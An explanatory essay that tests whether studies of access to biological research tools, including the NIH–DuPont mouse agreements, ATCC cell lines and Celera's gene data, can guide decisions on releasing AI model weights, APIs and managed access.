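# How far evidence on biological research tools transfers to access policy for AI models

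## Research tools, AI models and the forms access can take

Access policy for AI models concerns who may use a trained model, for which purposes, and whether they use it remotely or hold a copy. A laboratory that has trained a model useful to biologists can keep it private, answer other people's queries over a network, give copies to researchers it has checked, or post it online for anyone to download. Supporters of open AI models base part of their argument for posting on economists' studies of older biological research tools. These studies measured what happened to later science when the tools became easier to obtain, for instance after agreements that loosened the terms on certain engineered mice. Whether the results apply to AI models depends on how much a model has in common with those tools, and on what exactly the laboratory would release.

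### Tools and the work that follows from them

A research tool is something scientists use to make other discoveries, such as a mouse strain, a cell line, a database or a trained model. A mouse with a gene that makes it prone to tumours, for example, is valuable because of the experiments people run on it. The laboratory that bred it will think of only some of those experiments and can run only a few, so most of the value comes from work done elsewhere, often by people the maker has never met. This later work is called follow-on research. Economists usually measure it by counting the citations, papers or products that use or build on the tool. These counts are rough because authors cite tools they never used, and companies that use a tool in secret don't publish papers about it.

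The maker of a tool sets its access terms, which are the price, the licence, the permitted uses and the way a researcher gets it. The access burden is wider and covers everything a researcher must take on to use the tool, including expense, negotiation, delay and legal risk. A mouse that is free but takes eight months of letters between two universities' lawyers has a high access burden.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from practical access to it, which also depends on hardware, skill and documentation. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta offers for download. To run it on their own premises, users needed at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting the same model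 over a network cost $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $16 per million of output. These prices are from early 2025 and change quickly, but a small laboratory could easily have spent more running the downloaded model than renting it.

### What a model consists of

A model's code specifies a long calculation to perform on an input. The calculation contains a very large number of adjustable values, and training repeatedly makes small changes to these values until the outputs fit the training data. The resulting values are the weights. The code and weights together are enough to run the model and to alter it.

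Someone who has only a model's code has the method for producing the model but not the trained model itself. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, point out that a competent user who also has the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. They add that where most people can't get that much computing power, a developer can publish the code and data and still keep some control over who has the working model.

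Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output, without changing the model's weights. Each run uses computing power. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. With API access, the model stays on the owner's computers and the owner supplies the computing power. For example, a biologist's program might send a protein sequence over the network and receive a predicted structure in return.

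Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data to change what it does. Unlike inference, it changes the model's weights. A laboratory with a few thousand measurements on one family of enzymes could fine-tune a broad protein model to predict which variants will survive heat, using far less data and computing power than the original training took. Fine-tuning can also remove a developer's safeguards.

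### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk, divides a similar range into seven. The following six positions cover most of the ways developers handle access to scientific models.

| Access terms | What an outside researcher can do | What the researcher cannot do |
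|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Read what the laboratory publishes about the model | Run it |
| API only | Send inputs and receive outputs; sometimes fine-tune on the owner's computers | Inspect the weights, or keep a version after the owner changes it |
| Managed access | Use the API, or hold the weights, after passing a check | Use the model outside the approved purpose, or pass access on |
| Weights under a non-commercial licence | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model on local machines | Lawfully use it for business |
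| Weights for anyone | The same, with companies included | Repeat the training, or check what the data contained |
| Full release with data and code | Retrain the model from scratch and change any part of it | Nothing, given enough skill and computing power |

The order is looser than the table suggests because it mixes two separate choices, what the owner hands over and who qualifies to receive it. Managed access limits access to checked users or purposes, often with a record of use. It concerns who qualifies, so an owner can apply it to an API or to the weights themselves. Carter and Butchello's framework combines both choices. For a tool at the second of their four risk levels, they would let anyone use an API but would give the full model only to identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation.

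API access lets the owner log and screen requests, limit their number and cut users off. It also makes users dependent on the owner. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind an API can change without notice, which makes it harder for scientists to repeat an earlier analysis. Partly for such reasons, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise researchers to start with small, open models. A hosted version may also do less than a downloadable one. The public web server for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, handles a narrower set of binding molecules and chemical modifications than the downloadable program. However, users of a hosted model need no expensive chips and little programming. Carter and Butchello think that an API can reach more people than a download would,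 which seems right for biologists without a computing group.

GPT-Rosalind, a family of language models that OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, is a current example of managed access. OpenAI does not share the weights, and it limits who can use the models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes two tiers of access. Approval for the lower tier, meant for everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, does not carry over to the upper tier, and API use needs separate approval. Even approved organisations may use the models only for internal work, so a company cannot use them to build a product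 for customers.

Non-commercial licences let users hold a model's weights under certain conditions. Researchers at universities, non-profits and government bodies can request the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* through a form. The company decides at its sole discretion, usually within two or three business days. Users may not share the weights outside their organisation, use the model or its predictions commercially, or train a similar structure predictor on its predictions. AlphaFold 3 is therefore under both managed access and a non-commercial licence. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that makes predictions from DNA sequence, allow users to modify the released materials and distribute them within set limits. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, offers its ESM3 model through an API and a smaller version, ESM3-open, on a public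 page. Its *Community License Agreement* allows non-commercial organisations to use the smaller version's code and weights.

All these conditions are legal restrictions. Once a user has downloaded the file, nothing physically prevents a forbidden use. However, Google DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights and records who downloaded them, which may help it investigate a breach.

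An open-weight model is one whose weights can be downloaded, whether or not its training data and code are public. ESM3-open meets this definition, while AlphaFold 3 is a borderline case because Google DeepMind decides on each request for the weights. Users of an open-weight model can run it privately, keep one version indefinitely and fine-tune it without permission, and the owner cannot undo the release. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that copies survive elsewhere.

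People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because the label implies that the training data and training code are also public, under terms that allow any use. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence conditions and without training code. A biologist who wants to know whether a model has learned a general rule, or has merely seen the test proteins before, needs the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise says that the benefits of openness depend on how much the developer shares beyond the weights. They also depend on the cost of retraining. A university group might be able to afford to retrain a small protein model, but leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so their full release mostly helps people who want to study the data and the method.

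### Scientific models and general-purpose ones

"AI model" covers tools that biologists use in different ways. A protein structure predictor, such as AlphaFold 2 or its successor, takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of the atoms, with a measure of confidence. A genome language model treats DNA as text and learns to predict missing or upcoming letters. Researchers can then use it to estimate how unexpected a given mutation is. Large models of this sort are called scientific foundation models when they are trained on broad scientific data and adapted to many research tasks.

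General-purpose language models learn mainly from ordinary text. Stoltz and colleagues explain that these models predict a probable next token from the tokens before it, and that developers then fine-tune them for tasks such as answering questions. Scientists use them to search literature, write analysis code and plan experiments. GPT-Rosalind is also a language model, but OpenAI built it for biological reasoning and for operating databases and specialist models.

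Specialised models resemble a mouse strain more than general-purpose models do. They do a specific job for an identifiable group of users, who tend to cite them, so follow-on research can be counted. A general-purpose model that helped with the code in a thousand papers may be cited in very few of them. The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate in policy, because a language model that can operate a protein predictor gives its users some of the predictor's abilities without requiring them to learn how it works.

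### Four terms from economics and security

A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Published protein sequences and AI model weights are non-rival, but time on a microscope and the chips that run the models are rival.

A good is excludable if its owner can stop people from using it, as with a subscription database. A model behind an API is both non-rival and excludable. Its owner gives up most of the power to exclude people by posting the weights.

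Dual use means that something can be used for both legitimate research and serious harm. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads among people. Vaccine developers need such predictions, but someone could misuse them to design a worse variant.

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is possible with tools already available. If anyone can already download a model that designs toxins, a second model of equal ability adds little risk, though the first may have added a lot. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. A reviewer who compares each release only with the one before it could approve ten small increases in risk without noticing how large the total has become.

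### Difference-in-differences

Science grows, so use of a research tool might have increased even if its access terms had not improved. To test whether easier access causes more follow-on research, difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated group. Suppose the owner of cell line A drops its fee while the owner of cell line B keeps charging. The outcome measured is the number of papers per year that use each line.

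| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A (free from now on) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Line B (same fee as before) | 18 | 24 | +6 |

The estimate is (32 − 20) − (24 − 18) = 6 papers a year. Line A's growth alone would have given 12, and comparing the two lines only afterwards would have given 8. The method assumes that, with the fee in place, line A would have gained as many papers as line B did, reaching 20 + 6 = 26 rather than the 32 that appeared. In proportional terms, line A grew by 60 per cent and line B by a third, so the estimated rise is about 20 per cent (1.60 ÷ 1.33). Researchers who study citations often prefer the proportional version because heavily cited work tends to gain more citations in absolute terms.

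The estimate is valid only if both lines would have grown alike had neither owner changed anything, which nobody can observe directly. Economists usually check whether the two lines moved together in the years before the change. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. If the owner of line A dropped the fee because interest in the line was about to surge, the estimate would include that surge in the effect of dropping the fee.

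The calculation also goes wrong when researchers switch from one line to the other. Suppose that two of line A's papers each year come from groups that would otherwise have used line B. Without the change, B would have grown by 8 papers to 26, and A, growing by the same amount, would have had 28. Dropping the fee therefore gave A four more papers and B two fewer. The net gain is two papers a year, but the calculation still gives six.

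The estimate also covers only one change in access terms, the removal of a fee. Moving a model from an API to downloadable weights is a different change, and these four numbers don't measure its effect.

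## What the mouse agreements changed and what followed

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. OncoMouse technology inserts a cancer-causing gene into an embryo, so that the mouse and its descendants are prone to tumours. According to Science History Institute's *The Mouse That Changed Science*, Phil Leder developed it at Harvard with Timothy Stewart's help and some funding from DuPont. Harvard then licensed the patents exclusively to DuPont. The second method, Cre-lox, came from DuPont's own laboratories and uses an enzyme, Cre, that cuts DNA at short marker sequences called lox sites. If a biologist puts lox sites on both sides of a gene and arranges for only liver cells to make Cre, the mouse lacks that gene in its liver but has it everywhere else.

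Knock-out technology, which deletes a gene throughout the animal, was also patented, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent against researchers. They could get knock-out mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit mouse repository in Maine, for roughly the cost of supplying them.

DuPont's terms were much stricter. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes a licence that required annual reports on the progress of experiments and limited the informal exchange of mice between academics. The licence also included a reach-through claim, which is a tool owner's contractual claim on what users make with the tool. This gave DuPont revenue from any commercial application that came out of the work. Very few institutions signed. Some researchers tried and failed to get the patents invalidated, while others shared mice against their universities'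 advice. In their *Joint Recommendations*, two expert subgroups, on mouse genetics and mouse models of cancer, asked for limits on reach-through royalties and a solution to DuPont's "restrictive" patents.

### What "openness" meant

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, negotiated the solution with DuPont in two agreements. The first *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) covered Cre-lox and took effect on 1 July 1998. The second *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) covered OncoMouse technology and took effect a year later, though NIH signed it in January 2000. Both let NIH's own scientists use the patented technology free of charge for research and required DuPont to offer similar terms to the non-profit institutions that NIH funded.

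These terms still had many limits. A non-profit institution that received a mouse from NIH could use it only for internal, non-commercial research and could not pass it on, a rule the Cre-lox memorandum extended to offspring. Work for the direct benefit of a company needed a separate agreement with DuPont. The Cre-lox memorandum also excluded agricultural research and building libraries of altered mouse stem cells, while the OncoMouse memorandum ruled out testing compounds for any commercial purpose. A company that wanted a mouse made at NIH had to get a licence from DuPont and pay a fee, and NIH had to tell DuPont which company was asking and for what. DuPont could also request free samples of the materials NIH made, for its own research. Neither memorandum gave DuPont a share in what academics discovered, so the reach-through claim no longer applied to research within these limits.

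Researchers also needed a supplier. As Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, the Jackson Laboratory had a separate agreement with DuPont and committed to breeding Cre-lox mice and distributing them to academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers who had needed a costly licence now filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee.

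Economists who say these mice became more "open" mean that non-profit researchers could get them cheaply, on standard terms, for internal use. Companies still had to negotiate. This arrangement is closer to Google DeepMind's terms for the AlphaFold 3 weights, which go to approved non-commercial users, than to terms that let anyone download a file and use it for any purpose.

### Counting the follow-on research

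Murray and colleagues expected the agreements to change what academics studied as well as how much they published. In their model, an academic chooses her own projects. With probability α she takes the most practical next step on her current line of research, and otherwise she does something else. If other people's ideas and tools are easy to get, that "something else" has probability ϕ of being a useful step on another line that nobody is pursuing. The chance that someone is working on a given line's next step therefore rises from α to α + (1 − α)ϕ. With α = 0.6 and ϕ = 0.25, for example, it rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A company can order its scientists to take the practical step, so in the model this gain is specific to academia.

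Researchers who use a mouse strain customarily cite the article that first described it, so citations to these articles were used to test the prediction. The sample has 2,171 such articles, published from 1987 to 1998, with citations counted through 2006. The agreements affected 28 articles on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Onco mice. The comparison group consists of 1,895 articles on knock-out mice and 146 on mice with spontaneous mutations. Access terms for the mice in this group did not change.

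The analysis is difference-in-differences in its proportional form. In simplified notation, the regression is:

log(expected citations) = article + year + age + Ψ₀ × window + Ψ₁ × post

The "article" term accounts for some articles always being more popular than others. The "year" term accounts for changes in how much scientists cite in general, and the "age" term for the usual rise and decline in citations after publication. "Window" equals 1 for an affected article in the year of its agreement and the year after, because experiments begun under the agreement took time to be published. "Post" equals 1 for the same article in all later years. The estimate of Ψ₁ was 0.264. Because the left side is a logarithm, this means citations were multiplied by e^0.264, or about 1.30, so an article that would otherwise have had 10 citations a year had about 13.

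The table gives the main estimates. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Citations counted | Ratio in the 2009 working paper | Also in Aghion's 2016 slides |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.302 | Yes |
| All, first three years after the window | 1.220 | Yes |
| All, later years | 1.429 | Yes |
| To Cre-lox articles | 1.467 | Yes |
| To Onco articles | 1.267 | Yes |
| In 50 high-impact journals | 1.409 | No |
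| By new last authors / by old ones | 1.379 / 1.135 | Yes |
| From new institutions / from old ones | 1.269 / 1.127 | No |
| With new keywords / with old ones | 1.260 / 0.925 | Yes |
| In new journals / in old ones | 1.381 / 1.201 | Yes |

Aghion presented the slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), in a lecture nine months after the journal article came out. They repeat the working paper's estimates to the third decimal, although one slide gives the overall increase as about 20 per cent, which fits only the early years. They also start the sample in 1983, whereas the working paper and the American Economic Association's summary of the published article both give 1987 and a total of 2,171 mice. The abstract of the published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), reports more new researchers and more diverse research but gives no effect sizes. The ratios are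 therefore best cited as working-paper estimates.

The last author of a biology paper is usually the head of the laboratory. A last author counts as "new" if they had never before been last author of a paper citing the mouse in question, so many new last authors may have been experienced mouse geneticists who had worked with other strains. Neither the increase among old last authors nor the slight fall in old keywords was large enough to distinguish from no change.

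The citation database assigns the keywords, so authors could not make their work look novel by choosing unusual ones. New keywords normally become rarer as an article ages, because later users tend to study the same things as earlier users. The American Economic Association published a chart of this pattern for articles from 1992 to 1994. After 1999, new keywords kept declining for the knock-out articles but increased for the Cre-lox and Onco articles.

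In the published version, Murray and colleagues also found that the greater openness did not reduce the creation of new genetically engineered mice.

### Blocked access and legal threat

The two agreements solved different problems. Before 1998, no open repository, including the Jackson Laboratory, supplied Cre-lox mice. A biologist could ask a colleague who had made one, but the colleague often wanted co-authorship in return, and both of them risked a patent suit. Building her own mouse instead took at least 18 months and might still infringe DuPont's patent.

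Onco mice were easier to get than Cre-lox mice. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director openly defied DuPont by announcing that the laboratory would supply them without a licence from the company. Biologists could therefore obtain the mice without having the legal right to use them. This mattered most to people whose work might lead to a treatment, because DuPont could demand payment after they had invested in research that depended on the mice, a risk known as hold-up. The 1998 agreement gave researchers access to Cre-lox mice, whereas the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal threat from using Onco mice, which many could already obtain.

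Murray and colleagues compared citations in basic-science journals with citations in applied ones, which are closer to clinical work:

| Agreement | Basic journals | Applied journals |
|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox (1998) | 2.212 | 1.073 |
| Onco (1999) | 1.076 | 1.565 |

The two ratios near 1 are statistically indistinguishable from no change. Citations to Cre-lox articles in basic journals more than doubled, while the Onco agreement increased only applied citations. Aghion interprets this as two separate effects. Researchers who had been unable to get a tool explored once they had access, while those who had the tool but feared a later claim were encouraged to take existing ideas further towards use once that threat was removed.

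This reading is plausible, but the two agreements differed less than it suggests. Both brought in new last authors (a ratio of 1.65 for Cre-lox and 1.31 for Onco) and new keywords (1.40 and 1.21), so the Onco agreement widened exploration too. "Applied" here means academic papers in more clinical journals, not commercial drug development, which the OncoMouse memorandum prohibited without a further agreement.

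The authors also describe the journal scores inconsistently. In the working paper, the scale runs upwards from clinical observation to basic science, but Aghion's slides do the reverse, labelling journals with scores of 1 or 2 as basic and those with 3 or 4 as applied. This is probably a mistake on the slide. If the slide shows the coding actually used, the labels in the table above would have to be swapped, so anyone who relies on the contrast should check which coding was used.

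### How well the estimates hold up

The 130 affected articles are only 6 per cent of the sample, although the working paper's introduction puts the share at about 10 per cent. The standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 15 to 47 per cent for the overall increase, 17 to 84 per cent for Cre-lox alone and 13 to 42 per cent for Onco. These ranges overlap too much to show that the Cre-lox agreement had the larger total effect.

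The Cre-lox estimate also rests on little data from before the agreement. The average publication year of the 28 articles is 1996.7, so a typical one had only a year or two of citations by then. Citations to a new article usually rise in those years anyway. The regression corrects for this by assuming that citations follow the same age pattern for all the articles, most of which are about knock-out mice. If Cre-lox articles took longer to attract citations for other reasons, perhaps because the technique was harder to learn, the estimate would include some of that delay as an effect of the agreement.

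Murray and colleagues checked for such differences by giving the affected articles their own time trend. The ratio for all citations then dropped from 1.302 to 1.145 and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. However, the two ratios are not directly comparable, because 1.145 is the effect in the first year after the window, and in the same regression the ratio grows by about 5 per cent in each later year. After five more years it would be 1.145 × 1.05⁵, or about 1.46, which is close to the long-term estimate in the table. The results are therefore consistent with an effect that started small and grew.

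The check found almost no separate trend before the agreements, an estimated 0.3 per cent a year, but the margin of error allows for a prior trend of about 3 per cent a year in the affected articles' favour. Estimates for individual years also showed no significant rise before the agreements, but the authors acknowledge that these were imprecise because there were few affected articles.

Allowing for trends also weakens the finding about newcomers. The ratios become 1.117 for new last authors and 1.034 for old ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The gap between keywords remains clear, at 1.127 for new keywords and 0.984 for old ones. The evidence that the agreements led to new topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that they brought in new researchers.

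Murray and colleagues argue that scientists did not foresee the timing or scope of the agreements. Their argument is more convincing for Cre-lox than for OncoMouse. According to Fenwick's *Managing Innovation*, a law firm's account of the dispute, the OncoMouse negotiations took four years, and by the time they ended scientists had already seen DuPont make concessions on Cre-lox. Some scientists may have postponed Onco projects for a few months in the hope of better terms, which would slightly inflate the later increase.

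The study used citations to measure use of the mice. Its qualitative research suggested that most scientists who use a mouse cite its original article, and that a citation usually means the mouse was used. But before the agreements, someone who had an Onco mouse without a licence had a reason not to reveal it. If some of these people began to cite the article once their use was legal, part of the measured increase was existing use that had previously gone uncited. This is more of a concern for Onco mice, which circulated widely without licences, than for Cre-lox mice.

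Switching between tools is a larger uncertainty. The 30 per cent is an increase in the use of particular mice, and the increase in science overall could be much smaller. Murray and colleagues believe that scientists put off by DuPont's terms had done other projects instead, and a switch from other mice to the affected ones would barely change the regression's estimate. On average, the affected articles together received around 1,700 citations a year and the comparison articles around 41,000. If every extra citation to an affected mouse, perhaps 400 or 500 a year, came from a scientist who would otherwise have used a comparison mouse, citations to the comparison group would fall by only about 1 per cent. The estimated ratio would stay close to 1.30 even though the total amount of research had not grown. Switching could still have been worthwhile, since scientists would presumably switch to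 mice that suited their questions better, and the new keywords suggest that it led to more varied work.

The results also come almost entirely from academia. Of the papers that cited the mice, 97.5 per cent had at least one author at a public institution, and the agreements left companies' terms as they were. The study therefore doesn't show how companies would have responded to the new terms.

Murray and colleagues measured the number of later papers and the people, institutions, topics and journals associated with them. They did not try to measure harm. If someone had misused one of these mice, the estimates would have stayed the same, or risen slightly if other scientists had written papers about the misuse.

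## The argument from mice to models

The argument that supporters of open AI models build on the mouse results has four premises:

1. When research tools became cheaper to obtain, follow-on research increased and became more varied.
2. This happened because access terms were the obstacle that mattered.
3. Access terms are also the obstacle that matters for AI models.
4. Neither a drop in the supply of new tools nor harm from misuse cancels the gain.

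Therefore, developers should make model weights open to all.

Premises 1 and 2 are about biology, so studies of other biological tools can test them. Premises 3 and 4 are mostly about AI and need a different kind of evidence.

### Other tools that became easier to get

The largest measured effects come from cell lines. A biological resource centre collects living materials such as cells and microbes, checks their identity and sends them to researchers on request. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) studied three cancer-related collections that moved into the largest such centre, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia. The moves had little to do with demand for the cells. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering began handing over their collections in the early 1980s because money was short, and the third collection followed in 1994 when its curator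 left the National Cancer Institute.

The study compares 108 articles that first described these materials with 108 similar articles, each matched by journal and year. After the transfers, citations to the first group rose by an estimated 57 to 135 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40 per cent soon after a deposit and more than 125 per cent ten years later. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time nearly doubled, and almost all the extra citations came from papers that spanned more than one subject. Premise 1 therefore holds here for the variety of citing research as well as its quantity.

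Furman and Stern also looked for switching between tools, a large uncertainty in the mouse study. If scientists had merely replaced similar cells with the ATCC's, citations to closely related articles by the same authors should have dropped, but they rose. This makes switching a less likely explanation, although scientists could still have switched from materials that other groups had developed.

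The result fits premise 2 badly, however. The cells were publicly available before the moves, and no patents or transfer agreements covered them. If anything, the formal terms became slightly stricter, since the ATCC charged for materials (an average of $223 in this sample) and such centres use a standard transfer agreement. The moves instead improved the service, because the ATCC tests the cells it distributes. This mattered because a vigorous line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others and cast doubt on years of cancer research. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116 per cent for articles in lesser-known journals but only 70 per cent for those in leading ones, as one would expect if scientists valued the ATCC's checks more where they had less reason to trust the original work.

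Gene data are a closer comparison for AI models because, like weights, many people can use them at once. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied 1,682 human genes that the company Celera had sequenced by 2001 and the public Human Genome Project did not sequence until 2002 or 2003. In the meantime, Celera controlled the data by contract. Anyone could view them online or order a free DVD after agreeing not to commercialise or redistribute them, and academics could publish what they found. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, and universities and non-profits paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Everyone knew that the same genes would be free by 2003, but Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said the drug companies didn't want to wait.

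By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes that became available in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. These raw gaps exaggerate the effect of Celera's terms because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, about 15 per cent of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points, about 23 per cent of the average. Across all her methods and outcomes, she estimates the loss at roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

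Her most convincing test compares Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced. The yearly number of papers about the two groups soon converged. But through the end of the data, scientists had linked fewer genes in the 2003 group to a trait or disease, although the gap was statistically significant in only some years. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year a gene was under Celera's terms, and not making it up later.

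A loss of 20 to 30 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 25 to 43 per cent once the restriction ends, which is close to the estimate for mice. The Celera case also supports premise 2 better than the ATCC case does. Scientists could already see the data, so the contract is the most likely reason they did less with the data. It deterred them partly because they were unsure what it allowed. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

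### Patents and withheld materials

Gene patents appear to have had much less effect than Celera's contract. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have hidden any harm from the patents. Sampat and Williams used two methods designed to avoid this bias and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation.

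This was a change from earlier work. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), a blog post about an early version of the paper, put the earlier estimates at around 30 per cent and warned that they concerned intermediate steps, mostly citations. The post included the Celera study in that description, which is only partly fair because Williams had also counted diagnostic tests. The two studies of human genes do not contradict each other, because one is about a contract and the other is about patents.

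Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, explain this by distinguishing a legal right to exclude people from the practical ability to do so at low cost. To enforce a patent, its owner has to find out who is using the invention and then threaten or sue them, and suing a university over basic research rarely pays. A laboratory can withhold a cell line by ignoring requests for it.

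With Charlene Cho, Walsh and Cohen had surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government bodies and non-profits. Only 5 per cent regularly checked whether someone held a patent relevant to their research. The survey compared the trouble caused by patents with the trouble researchers had in getting materials from others:

| | Other people's patents | Other people's materials |
|---|---|---|
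| How many met the obstacle | 8% believed they had used patented knowledge in the past two years | 19% had their latest request refused |
| Project delayed by more than a month | 5 of 381 researchers in two years | About 1 in 6 researchers a year |
| Project abandoned | None in two years | About 1 in 14 researchers a year |

The delays and abandoned projects in the right-hand column concern materials held by other academics. Refusals were more common when many laboratories were competing on a topic and when the material was a drug. Whether the material was patented did not significantly affect refusals. Contracts caused some problems even when the owner was willing to share. In 8 per cent of requests, negotiating the transfer agreement stopped the research for more than a month, and 29 per cent of signed agreements contained a reach-through claim.

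The survey has clear weaknesses. Only 40 per cent of those approached responded, and researchers who supplied materials reported about half as many refusals as those who requested them. A researcher who had avoided a heavily patented field years earlier would also have had no abandoned project to report. But the pattern was similar where patents should have mattered most. In a separate group of 93 scientists working on three commercially valuable proteins, 3 per cent had stopped a project in the past two years because of a patent, while 30 per cent had not received the last material they asked for.

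These studies suggest that contracts and withheld materials slowed research more reliably than patents did. The mouse case is consistent with this. DuPont's power came from patents, but much of the difficulty for biologists came from its demanding licence and, for Cre-lox mice, the lack of a supplier.

### Closed weights and licence clauses

If this pattern carried straight over to AI, closed weights would correspond to withheld materials and licence clauses to patents. A developer that keeps its weights private would then hold research back, whereas one that posts them under a restrictive licence would do little damage because academics would ignore the restrictions.

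The first half of the comparison works fairly well. A developer that withholds weights doesn't have to detect or sue anyone, and an outsider can't get around the refusal by ignoring it. Making a substitute is also slow and expensive, as it was for a biologist who had to build her own Cre-lox mouse. The main difference is that the owner of a closed model can let outsiders use it through an API, while a laboratory that withheld its cells usually gave others nothing. Closed weights are therefore most like withheld materials when there is no API, or when a project needs something the API doesn't provide.

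The second half is weaker. A patent applies even to people who have never heard of it, which is why so many academics could disregard patents without deciding to break a rule. Someone who downloads weights under a licence has usually agreed to its terms first, and their university may have read those terms too. That is much closer to Celera's contract, which let academics use the data freely but not redistribute them or turn them into products, as current non-commercial model licences tend to do. If licence clauses affect research as Celera's did, they could cause a substantial loss even when every academic can get the weights.

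It is unclear how much of the loss would fall on academics. Williams did not estimate separate effects for academic and commercial users, and the diagnostic tests in her data came from companies as well as university hospitals. Celera was also pursuing patents on its genes, so some researchers may have been worried about future patents rather than the contract they had signed. The case is good evidence that vague or restrictive contracts can reduce research on freely viewable data, but it doesn't show how much a clearly written non-commercial licence would reduce such research.

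### What the 30 per cent measures

Premise 2 is sometimes taken to mean that easier access raises follow-on research by 30 per cent. The mouse estimate actually combines two things: how far the access burden fell, and how strongly researchers responded to the fall. In simplified form:

log(ratio of citations) = fall in access burden × response per unit of fall

For a ratio of 1.30, the left side is about 0.26. That number could come from a large fall with a weak response (2 × 0.13) or a small fall with a strong response (0.5 × 0.52). Murray and colleagues estimated only the product. Applying their percentage to an AI model requires assuming that both factors are the same as for mice, or that any differences cancel out.

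An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model receives ten citations a year, two from each of five research communities. If new access terms had the same effect on all five communities as the agreements had on mouse research, the total would rise from 10 to 13. Now suppose that only one community, a fifth of the would-be users, faces a barrier comparable to DuPont's terms. The others already have adequate access or are held back by something else. Removing the barrier raises that one community's citations from 2 to 2.6 and leaves the other eight citations as they were:

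1 + (0.2 × 0.30) = 1.06

The total goes from 10 to 10.6, an increase of 6 per cent rather than 30.

This calculation still assumes that all the mouse researchers had faced the barrier. If only 60 per cent of the research had been subject to it, that part must have grown by 50 per cent to produce an overall rise of 30 per cent. The one affected community would then also grow by 50 per cent, and the ratio for the model would be 1 + (0.2 × 0.50) = 1.10. The mouse data don't show which figure is better, because they don't include the number of potential users the old terms had deterred.

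The true effect could also be larger than 30 per cent. Outsiders cannot run a model that its developer keeps entirely private. If such a model were the only one suited to a certain problem, releasing it might have a much larger effect, closer to the one the Cre-lox agreement had on basic research.

The effects found in the biological studies range from almost none for gene patents to an increase of up to 135 per cent for cell lines. Part of that range may arise because the studies measured different outcomes. But the changes in access also differed greatly, and there is no reason to expect a single percentage to apply to them all. A forecast for a particular model would have to start by identifying who wants to use it but cannot, and what is stopping them.

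### From researchers to everyone

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They imply that cheap access produces more research than costly access. The conclusion is a recommendation for one of the most permissive forms of access, although several others would also be cheap for researchers. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that no narrower arrangement would achieve most of the same gain.

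The mouse agreements count against that premise. They brought their benefits even though they covered only non-commercial research at non-profit institutions. The ATCC also charged a fee and supplied materials on standard terms. In the MIT News article, Stern says the policy lesson is that people should be able to "get the materials they need at reasonable prices in an efficient way", which is a much weaker demand than free copies for everyone.

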